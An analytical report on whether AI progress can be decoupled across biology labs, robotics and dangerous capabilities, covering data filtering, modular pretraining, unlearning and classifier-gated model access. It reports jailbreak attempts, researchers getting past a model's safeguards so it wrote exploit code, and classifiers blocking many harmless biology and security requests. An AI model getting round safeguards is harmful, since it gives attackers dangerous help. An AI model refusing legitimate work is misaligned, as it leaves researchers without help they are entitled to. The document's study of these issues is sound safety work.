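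Both groups of researchers used models from about mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain the difference. A better explanation is that a model can produce the answer to a computer problem, but in a laboratory the novice still has to do the work, and one mistake can spoil the whole task, as with exploits. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both studies, also suggests that language models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

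The participants' experiences fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. When a task required precise genetic sequences, the models often gave wrong ones, and novices would struggle to notice such errors. People who used the language models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task for which the researchers checked this. Over the eight weeks, the group with language models came to see them as less useful, while the group without them became more convinced that they would have helped.

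Neither study measures how much current models can help a novice. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical questions for virologists, experts score about 22%, and the novices with mid-2025 language models scored 28%. Anthropic reports a score of 59% for Opus 5 working alone. A newer model would probably make fewer of the errors that misled people in the laboratory, and it may be better at judging a photograph of the user's cells, but the user would still have to do the laboratory work by hand. Hong and colleagues also warn that their result may not apply once people can connect language models to laboratory equipment.

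### Laboratories that run themselves

If robots carry out an experiment, software can plan, schedule and check more of the work, so AI can speed up a larger share of the cycle. In the formula, this means a higher f, which can matter more than a faster model:

| Share of the cycle that AI can speed up (f) | AI twice as fast | AI ten times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
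| 0.7 | 1.54 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

When AI is ten times as fast, raising f from 0.4 to 0.9 more than triples the speed-up. Making AI instant while f stays at 0.4 increases the speed-up by only about 7%. Automation also makes biology more sensitive to further progress in AI. If AI is already ten times as fast, making it another 1% faster speeds up the cycle by almost 0.5% when f is 0.9, but by only 0.06% when f is 0.4. In countries that automate their laboratories, the pace of biology may therefore depend more on progress in AI.

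OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) presents automated laboratories as a way to remove the main constraint in much of biology, the need to repeat experiments many times. OpenAI's project with Ginkgo supports part of this claim, because the last three rounds of experiments took only two months. But that is still about three weeks per round, even though GPT-5 could interpret the results within minutes and each plate needed only about a day in the incubator. Most of the time must have gone into running dozens of plates, preparing materials and fixing problems.

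*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutoDNA, a more general system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. *Nature* published the work in November 2026. A user describes an experiment in ordinary language, and several AI agents then search the literature, plan the work, write code for the instruments, and revise the plan based on the results. In one demonstration, the system stored digital data in DNA and read it back without errors. This took 11,382 equipment operations, according to *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) in the newspaper *China Science Daily*.

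EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026) reports that AutoDNA matched experts' yields in making DNA and ran several experiments at once 3.2 times faster. The speedup measures how much work the laboratory completes in a given time, not how long one experiment takes. A laboratory that runs three experiments side by side gets three times as many results, but a scientist who needs the first result before planning the second still waits as long as before. Automation therefore helps most when a project can test many candidates at once.

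Turner's *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) points out that AutoDNA's demonstrations involved DNA and RNA but no living cells or animals. People also prepared the reagents, replaced supplies, interpreted some of the results and stepped in when equipment failed. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes a system that does work with living cells, an updated version of the robot scientist Eve in Sweden, which studies baker's yeast. Eve finds open questions, proposes experiments to answer them, evaluates the results and uses them to choose what to do next. But yeast is cheap, hardy and fast-growing, so success with it is little evidence that such a system could handle experiments on human tissue or mice.

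Some of the remaining delays are in software. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) reports that setting up an experiment on a laboratory robot is surprisingly slow, and that the laboratory has built an AI system to translate scientists' goals into instructions for the robot. Better language models should keep shortening this step.

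Other problems are physical, and better planning can't remove them. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination, mixed-up samples, drift and unnoticed failures. Unnoticed failures are especially harmful in an automated cycle, because the model will design its next experiments around a false result. Someone also has to repair the machines, as the title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests.

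Automation also makes materials a larger share of the cost. Smith and colleagues found that reagents and disposable supplies, not salaries, dominate spending in an automated laboratory, and cheaper AI would hardly reduce that bill. A new drug or vaccine also has to go through clinical trials, which often take years because researchers need to follow patients over time. If f is 0.9 in the laboratory but laboratory work takes up only a third of a drug's development time, f for the whole project is 0.3, and even unlimited AI speed would make development only 1.43 times faster.

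A vaccine helps the public only after trials, approval and manufacturing, while someone who wants to do harm can skip the trials and approval. Faster laboratory work could therefore help attackers sooner than defenders, even if it speeds up both groups' research equally.

A lack of hands-on skill is one of the barriers that still hold back untrained attackers, and automated laboratories could weaken that barrier. Turner notes that AutoDNA still relies on human expertise, but that it can come from the people who built and run the system rather than the person requesting the experiment. No one has yet shown that a novice could use such a laboratory for dangerous work, or measured how much it would help.

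An automated laboratory also gives its operators a chance to refuse dangerous requests, which is valuable because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors of its own. AutoDNA simulates each experiment before running it, but the simulation checks only for technical errors, such as taking a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. Turner argues that operators should also screen every experiment for misuse, control who can use the system, and record who approved the work. That screening would have to be hard to evade, since an attacker could split a dangerous project into steps that each look harmless and send them to different laboratories.

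## Robotics: when AI is only one part of the machine

Besides AI, a humanoid robot needs motors, sensors, hands and a battery, and somebody has to manufacture them all. Any of these parts could become the bottleneck, so robotics could keep pace with AI for several years and then fall behind.

### From camera images to movement

Language models were first used in robotics for planning. In 2022 Google researchers introduced SayCan, in which a language model broke jobs like cleaning up a spill into steps like fetching a rag. Separate software had to turn each step into movement, which proved harder than the planning, as Williams recounts in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026).

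A year later, Google researchers trained one model to produce the movements itself. They started with a language model that could already interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first *vision-language-action model*. It receives a written instruction and an image from the robot's camera, then predicts a sequence of numbers, much as a language model predicts the next words. The numbers specify how the gripper should move and turn. The motors make that small movement, the camera supplies a new image, and the model predicts again.

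The robot model RT-2 could pick up a banana and move it to the number 3. It had already learned what bananas and numerals look like from text and images, so it needed robot demonstrations mainly to learn how to move. Progress in general AI therefore improves part of a robot model without new robot data, but the rest still depends on data from robots.

Bigger models are not always better for robots, because a robot has to react in time. The largest version of RT-2 ran on four AI chips outside the robot and issued only one to three commands a second. Newer systems divide the work between models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's system, in which a reasoning model watches the room, plans the steps and checks progress, while a vision-language-action model moves the body. A smaller version runs on the robot without an internet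 connection.

### General models in a humanoid body

Until recently, general language models were poor at controlling robots directly. Anthropic found that they mostly failed when driving a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when supervising a pre-trained controller. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was much better at specifying exact gripper positions. It briefly led the robot-control benchmark RoboDojo, ahead of specialised models.

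*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a November test in which a testing company gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten household and light industrial tasks, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

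The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. But 40 of the 61 successes came from four tasks that it completed every time: walking to a goal, playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. In 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, all the models together got five dishes into the rack. None got any laundry into the washing machine. Since every model had the same simulated body, which never wears out or overheats, the differences between their scores came from the AI alone.

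These skills are closely tied to the rest of a model's abilities. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compared 21 language models and found a rank correlation of 0.81 between their coding and robot control scores. The link is plausible because the models control robots by writing code, but the sample again mixes older and newer models.

The newest leading models do better on Playground than their coding scores predict. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above its predicted level, and Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above. On Playground's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival, so these gaps multiply the two models' odds by about nine and three, respectively. Gemini 4 Carbon improved greatly at coding, but its Playground score stayed close to the predicted level.

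Playground suggests that developers have begun to train their models specifically for robots, but its data can't confirm this. Better vision is another possible cause, since GPT-6.2 Astra is also well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on visual benchmarks. Playground controlled for coding and an index of general ability, but not separately for vision. If robot training is the cause, a developer could slow robot control without slowing coding by leaving that training out. If vision is the cause, this would be much harder, because customers want good vision for many other purposes.

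*Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying, "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." The correlation with coding makes that claim too strong, but Brooks has a better case on manipulation. In a simulated contest described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four leading general models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one test, a model recognised a pot but held it badly until the researchers told it to use the handles.

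### The 96% result at Mercedes-Benz

Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced Google DeepMind's vision-language-action model of the same name. As 凤凰网科技 reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the model controlled the arms and hands of Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, while a separate reasoning model tracked the job. The robot moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the line needed them, and it succeeded 96% of the time.

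It would be a mistake to conclude that the specialised system is 35 points better than GPT-6.2 Astra:

| | Simulated humanoid test | Factory proof of concept |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Unitree G1 | Apollo 2 |
| Setting | Simulation, with a new scene each time | Two working car plants |
| Tasks | Ten | One |
| Preparation | Five practice attempts per task | Weeks of further training |
| Scored attempts | 100 | Not disclosed |
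| Success rate | 61% | 96% |

The choice of tasks alone could reverse the ranking. If Artificial Analysis had tested only the task closest to factory work, fitting a part onto a cart, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored 100%. Ten attempts are weak evidence, though, because a robot that succeeds 75% of the time would get ten out of ten in about one of every 18 such tests. A fair comparison would run both systems on the same robot, with the same parts and the same preparation.

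Even a 96% success rate may not be enough for a factory. A robot that packs 500 containers in a shift would get 20 of them wrong, and somebody would have to notice and correct each one. Google DeepMind did not disclose how fast the robot worked, which matters just as much on a production line. But the result shows that a specialised system can work outside the laboratory. 宋 reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026) that, according to Apptronik's chief executive, performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line.

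### Data that somebody has to collect

Language models learned from text that people had already written. Hardly any comparable record of robot movements existed, so developers have had to make one. Usually a person operates the robot by remote control and repeats a task hundreds of times, as the designer of a set of humanoid challenges explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. If each of RT-2's 130,000 demonstrations took one minute, they would total more than 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person.

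The same designer had expected that inserting a key would require a sense of touch, but the company Physical Intelligence did it using only cameras and more demonstrations. Lin, Hu and colleagues, in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), found that performance in new places rose roughly as a power law with the number of different environments and objects in the training data. Extra demonstrations with the same objects in the same place soon stopped helping. Four people collected enough data in one afternoon for robots to reach about 90% success on two simple tasks in new environments.

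Under a power law, every doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. If each doubling removed 30%, cutting the failure rate from 40% to 4% would take about six and a half doublings, or nearly 90 times as much data. Going from 4% to 0.4% would multiply the data needed by nearly 90 again, so a robot that quickly becomes impressive can still take a long time to become dependable.

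AI is helping developers get more use out of this data. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that skills one of its models learned on a two-armed robot also worked on a humanoid. Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples. Williams expects roboticists to use GPT-6 Astra to create simulations and training data. If that works, a general model could speed up robotics even when it is too slow to control a robot, and the pace of robotics would be more closely tied to that of AI.

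### Hands, batteries and safety approval

Hands are a common point of failure, but it is hard to tell whether the hand or the model is responsible for a failure. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists results for Apollo with a five-fingered hand. The robot succeeded in 92% of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb, but only 36% at screwing one in, 44% at tying a rubbish bag and 32% at using a dustpan. The hand was evidently strong and nimble enough to turn a bulb, so the low score for screwing one in probably reflects the difficulty of lining up the thread. Better control might solve that, although a finer sense of touch could also help.

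Other limits are physical. Each joint needs an *actuator*, usually a motor with gears, so 100,000 robots like the G1 would need 2.9 million actuators. Unitree says the G1's battery lasts about two hours. Software that moves the robot more efficiently could extend this a little, but a full working day would require better batteries, frequent charging or spare packs.

Safety approval depends only partly on AI. Gemini Robotics 2's reasoning model can detect people nearby and stop the robot if one comes too close. General progress in AI also helps robots refuse harmful requests. On Google DeepMind's test of disguised requests, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the older robotics model. But cutting the power, the simplest way to make an industrial arm safe in an emergency, may cause a two-legged robot to fall on someone. Engineers have to solve that through the design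 of the machine and its surroundings, and then convince a regulator or customer that the solution works.

### Production and cost

The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, mostly machines such as fixed arms. Humanoid makers would have to increase production about fortyfold to match that. A new AI model can reach every compatible robot within days, but making more robots requires buildings, suppliers and trained staff.

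This doesn't mean that hardware is already the main bottleneck. In an opinion article in July 2026, The Straits Times' *Humanoids have bodies. They still need brains* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke described hundreds of humanoids at a Shanghai exhibition and argued that they lacked something closer to common sense. The costs of using a general model point the same way. On the hardest tasks in a benchmark with real robots, Playground found that the best language model succeeded about one time in ten, at a cost of $115 in computing and 30 minutes per completed task. The cost depends on how often the model fails:

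cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Each attempt therefore costs about $11.50 and takes three minutes. If the model succeeded nine times in ten, a completed task would cost about $13, even if computing became no cheaper. Playground projects roughly that success rate within a year if the pace since September continues, but three months is a short period to extrapolate from. At the pace of the previous two years, the model would complete only about a quarter of these tasks by then.

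The AI in such a system currently costs far more than the body. Computing costs $230 an hour, while a Unitree G1, launched at $16,000, would cost about $2.70 an hour if it lasted for 6,000 hours of work, before repairs and electricity. Halving the price of AI would therefore almost halve the total cost. If computing fell to $0.30 an hour, AI would make up only a tenth of the total, and halving its price again would save just 5%. A small model that runs on the robot may already be close to that point. As AI gets cheaper, the cost of using robots should depend more on how cheaply companies can make them and how long they last.

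Companies also need time to adapt their work to a new technology, as they did with electric motors. Autocar's *Mercedes-Benz begins using AI robotics to make its cars* (2025) reported in March that Mercedes-Benz was testing Apollo robots and planned to introduce humanoids across its American and European lines. Twenty months later, the robots sorting brackets were still a proof of concept.

### Driverless cars

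Driverless cars show how long the gap between ability and deployment can last. In 2009, Google began the project that became Waymo, whose cars now give more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) describes the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

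Nevertheless, on November 11 California barred the cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car crashed, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

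The crash figures are compatible with the ban, because an average over millions of mostly ordinary miles gives little information about rare situations. Regulators have good reason to worry about those situations. Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so a mistake such as misreading a road closure could recur across the whole fleet, which one human driver's mistake would not. Better AI should make such mistakes rarer, but the company still needs many miles of driving to show that it has. Humanoids in homes and factories will raise similar problems if large numbers of them share one model.

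### Whether robotics can be paced on its own

Governments can slow robotics through its physical supply chains, an option they lack with software. A company can copy a model onto thousands of computers, but every new robot needs its own body, and officials can count factories and shipments. The United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Chinese companies make many of the robot bodies that Google's software might otherwise run on.

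Such a restriction could slow the spread of robots in one country while barely affecting language models, whose developers earn most of their money from software. Better AI currently helps robotics much more than having more robots helps AI, although movement data might become more valuable to general models later. A government that wanted to speed up robotics alone could pay for better robot hands, batteries or shared collections of demonstrations.

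But better AI also makes robots more worth building, because models and robot bodies make each other more useful. 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) predicts that makers of robot bodies and dexterous hands will benefit as general models learn to control them. It reports that OpenAI plans to demonstrate a humanoid in 2027, and that Nvidia and Agile Robots plan to release a robot early that year. A limit on robot hardware would face growing pressure from companies that have capable models but no robots for them to control. Restricting motors and batteries would also harm other industries, because cars and power tools use them too.

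Limits on new robots also don't affect existing ones, including more than four million industrial robots. *Robot-Use Agents* suggests that AI agents may soon be able to operate any robot connected to the internet, though delays and unreliability are still obstacles. Many older machines lack the cameras or hands to benefit much, but adding a camera is far easier than starting production at a new factory.

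If the American ban takes full effect, it could test whether the use of robots can be separated from progress in AI. Researchers could track how many robots are at work in the United States and in countries without a ban, and compare this with how quickly American models improve at controlling robots. If the number of robots in the United States fell behind while the models kept improving at their previous pace, the ban would have separated the two. If American factories quickly replaced the missing imports, the ban would have changed who makes the robots without slowing their spread for long.

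## Separating abilities inside AI systems

Governments can count robots and stop shipments of them, but an AI model's knowledge of viruses is supplied together with its knowledge of vaccines. To hold back one ability and keep the other, a developer has to separate them inside the model or control who uses it. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what AI models can do, places such controls at three levels: the training data, the learning process and the finished system. Controls on data and learning can change what the model is able to do, while controls on the finished system change only what its users can get from it.

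### Leaving material out of the training data

The simplest method is *data filtering*, which means removing documents about a dangerous subject before training. This is hard to do well because a training set contains hundreds of millions of documents and the dangerous ones look much like the useful ones.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter for training data. A program first searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology, and passed more than 90% of the documents without further review. A small AI classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then judged the rest. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. In the last phase of training, which used more specialised text, the term search alone would have removed 9.4% of documents, while the two stages together removed 5.0%.

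The researchers then trained several models from scratch on differently filtered data, and one on unfiltered data. Each had 6.9 billion *parameters*, the numbers a model learns in training, and processed 550 billion tokens. The unfiltered model served as a control, which Anthropic's attempt to hold back Opus 4.7 lacked.

Testing the models on real weapons knowledge would have been dangerous, so O'Brien and colleagues used a multiple-choice exam on harmless biology related to such weapons as a proxy. The exam was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while guessing should score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and wrote a second version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers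 saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

These models were weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered one could answer half of the original exam, and they tested factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or troubleshoot an experiment. A leading model might work out some of the missing facts from general biology.

Filters also remove a lot of harmless and sometimes useful text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the Deep Ignorance classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags for removal are hazardous. Standard tests may not reveal this loss, because few of their questions cover the borderline subjects where a biologist would notice it.

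Filtered models lack the knowledge that was removed, but O'Brien and colleagues found that they could still use it when given a passage that contained the answer. Although this weakens the safeguard, a company that runs the model on its own computers could use it to benefit vetted researchers by giving only them access to a library of the missing material.

The separation lasted longer than any the researchers could create after training. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much deliberate tampering as models with the best existing post-training safeguards.

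O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. If so, filtering suits some parts of biology much better than it suits cyber. Opus 5 became good at exploits without deliberate cyber training, so there may be no small set of documents to leave out. A developer who removed enough code from the training data to prevent the skill would probably end up with a model that is poor at programming.

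### Filtering protein models of different sizes

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering the training data of specialised biology models. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, the protein language model that Opus 5 outscored. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms (4.8% of the data), and their narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect people (0.11%).

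One test asked the models to predict how mutations affect a protein, and scored them by rank correlation with laboratory measurements. The table shows how much the score rose between the smallest model and the largest, with no filter and with one that removed every viral protein but kept the relatives:

| Training data | Gain on viral proteins | Gain on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.196 | 0.232 |
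| Without viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

Filtering cut the gain on viral proteins by 64% and the gain on other proteins by less than 1%. If improvement with model size counts as progress, the coupling strength from viral to other proteins is about 0.01, or near 0.1 even on a pessimistic reading of the margins of error. A developer can therefore hold back this ability with almost no loss in the model's other abilities.

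Learning about other proteins improves a model's performance on viral proteins much more than the reverse. Models trained without any viral proteins still made 36% of the usual gain on them, so some of what a model learns from other proteins carries over to viruses. A better protein model will be somewhat better at viral proteins even if its developer filters the data carefully.

Filtering reduced larger models' performance on viral proteins more, mainly because unfiltered models improve so much on these proteins as they grow. Much of the loss was on retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models predicted best. Among models with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest but had only about 1.6 times the effect on predicting viral sequences. The narrowest filter also had little effect on predictions for families left in the data, so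 a developer can target it fairly precisely.

People can restore some removed abilities. Doing so took more resources as model size increased, but the amount was still modest for the largest model in the study. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the models or the relevant data may also be necessary. If the resources needed keep rising with model size, filtering could become a serious obstacle in much larger models. But specialised biology models are usually small, and their developers typically let anyone download them.

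The trend with size is also uncertain because the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter. They trained for less than a third as many steps as ESM-2's developers did, and the effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped, so longer training might have produced a larger separation.

### Putting knowledge in a part that can be removed

Filtering the training data produces a model without the ability. A vaccine laboratory that needs the ability would require a second model, and training a leading model twice is extremely expensive. Several researchers have therefore tried to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model, so that a developer can train the model once and delete that part for most users.

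Shilov and colleagues tried to separate knowledge of biology from the other abilities of a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small share of the parameters for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved parameters. During training on articles labelled as something else, the reserved parameters were turned off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. Articles with uncertain labels could change any parameter. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

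This method tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. If a filter misses a biology article, the whole model learns from it. In the divided model, the reserved part soon becomes the best place to store biology, so even unlabelled biology articles mostly change that part. At any given level of general knowledge, the divided model retained less biology than models trained with either of two filters, but it needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general knowledge. The removal was about as durable as filtering, and about seven times as durable as a leading method of removing knowledge after training.

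*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer of a model. When the model trains on a virology paper, the general part and the virology module process it together. The module always learns from the paper, but the general part learns from it only some of the time. Letting the general part learn more often makes the model better at virology but leaves more virology knowledge behind after the module is removed.

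Their main experiment had four modules: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Since each module can be on or off, one training run gives 16 (2⁴) versions of the model. A developer who relied on filtering would need 16 training runs to get them.

The researchers measured what remained of each subject by comparison with an ordinary model trained on everything:

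compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to predict the subject's text equally well ÷ training it received in full

A ratio of 1 means nothing is missing, and 0 means everything is. In a trial with children's stories, the ratio averaged 0.95 for topics whose module was on. For stories about deadlines, one topic whose module was off, it was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without those stories. Removal was far from total by this measure, probably because most of what helps a model predict one children's story also helps it predict any other.

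Compared with small models, more of what large models learn about a subject is specific to that subject. As Roland and colleagues increased model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between removed and retained subjects widened with both GRAM and filtering. This is encouraging for larger models, but the two largest sizes had only one run each. GRAM had its biggest advantage over filtering when only half the training text had labels, with a ratio for removed subjects of 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering.

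The cybersecurity results offer limited reassurance because the researchers measured how well the model predicted security papers, not whether it could build an exploit. The module learned from security research papers, while the general part learned from a large collection of ordinary code. With the module off, a more capable model might predict security papers poorly and still be able to break into software, because its programming skill would be in the general part. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when abilities overlap this much.

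*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) suggests that the overlap arises because harmful and harmless tasks in these fields use the same vocabulary, and a model processes them in much the same way until its later layers. Ronchetti tried to remove hazardous cyber knowledge from trained models by changing only what the models did not use to answer matching harmless questions. Accuracy on the harmless questions stayed above 99%, but much of the hazardous knowledge remained. On a test of that knowledge, one model fell from 41.1% to 39.1% and another from 38.4% to 31.5%. Since guessing scores 25%, the method removed about an eighth of the first model's hazardous knowledge and half of the second's.

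Anthropic collaborated on GRAM but has not used it in any production model and is not sure it ever will, according to the company's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Nobody knows whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. An online discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues also covers whether removing knowledge will matter once models can work it out for themselves. Working it out would at least take more computing than remembering it.

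A developer could find out whether exploit-building can be separated from programming ability by training a strong programming model with a security module and testing it with the module on and off. If turning the module off made ExploitBench scores fall sharply while programming scores stayed the same, the two abilities would be separable.

### Narrow models in place of general ones

A developer can also avoid combining the abilities in the first place. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and can't write an exploit. A collection of such narrow systems, each built for one science, would be what Sandbrink and colleagues call a substitute technology, which offers similar benefits at less risk. If narrow systems could deliver most of AI's benefits to medicine, a government could slow general AI without delaying many cures.

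Narrow models can still be dangerous. Maiwald and colleagues warn that specialised biology models could help someone design dangerous pathogens, and their small size makes them easy to share and modify. A narrow design keeps a biology model from gaining cyber abilities, but it doesn't separate good uses of biology from bad ones.

The main objection is that general models now do much of the same work. They have outscored an older protein model on the kind of task it was built for, operated protein-design tools and built specialised models of their own. They also do things that no protein model does, such as proposing hypotheses in molecular biology. In a blind comparison run by Anthropic, the company's scientists preferred Mythos 5's hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. A laboratory working independently on the same problem found support for one of the hypotheses, which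 proposed a new mechanism for a bacterial protein.

In another exercise, Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three pairs with a specialist in plant disease. Six pairs are too few to show that the model made specialist knowledge unnecessary, and nobody tested the plans in a field. But the work involved reading across several subjects and combining the results, and a narrow model is little help with that.

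The bottleneck formula shows what a laboratory might lose by giving up general models. Suppose that narrow tools can automate tasks that fill 20% of a research cycle, and that a general model using the same tools can automate tasks that fill 40%. If both work instantly, the cycle becomes at most 1.25 times as fast with the narrow tools and 1.67 times as fast with the general model. These shares are invented, and the real ones surely differ between fields. To find them, researchers could give one group of biologists the best narrow tools and another group the same tools plus a general model, then compare what each group completes in the laboratory.

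A narrow model stays narrow, but its user can have a general model operate it. Narrow models are therefore a way to keep some of the benefits of AI if general models become scarce or restricted, but building them doesn't slow the development of general models.

### One model with two sets of permissions

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. The two models have identical *weights* (parameters), but Fable 5 comes with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. They also screen for attempts to copy the model's abilities or use it to build rival frontier models. When a classifier flags a request, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, and the user is told.

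Such permissions can be precise. Mythos 5 lifts the cyber restrictions for software defenders, while Anthropic planned a separate programme to lift the biology and chemistry restrictions for selected researchers and leave the cyber ones in place. Developers could offer similar choices with GRAM by switching modules on and off, but they would have to train the model differently, which classifiers don't require.

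The classifiers can keep people with legitimate requests from getting help. Anthropic reported that they reacted in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes harmful requests and covers all users, most of whom never ask about viruses or exploits, so it doesn't measure how often legitimate requests are refused. If 2% of sessions concerned biology and the classifiers reacted in every one, biologists would lose the model's help with their work, but the overall rate would rise by only two percentage points.

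Anthropic later said it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing that many of them were harmless, so that people in other fields could use the model sooner. Similarly, it still tells users of its Fable models, including Fable 5.2, to expect frequent switches to a weaker model during routine security work.

The classifiers held up well in early tests. Participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal *jailbreak* and found none. A universal jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks that nobody can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

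Even perfect classifiers would only control who can use an ability, without removing it from the model. Fable 5's weights contain everything that Mythos 5 can do, so a thief who copied them would get the unrestricted model. Anthropic judged that a highly capable state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining the restricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. With GRAM or filtering, a company could store a public version that lacked most of the restricted knowledge, although with GRAM it would still have to guard the full version.

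Access rules also barely slow development, because a company can keep building on a model that the public can't use. They can slow the spread of a skill, which may give defenders enough time to repair their software first. But we can't learn from them how tightly cyber ability is coupled to programming ability, because the development of both continues.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using either model, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models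 down for everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

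If that is right, the withdrawal did almost nothing to limit access to dangerous abilities, because the demonstrated ability was already widely available. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government's letter did not detail its concern. Officials may also have worried more about what else the same technique might unlock than about these particular flaws.

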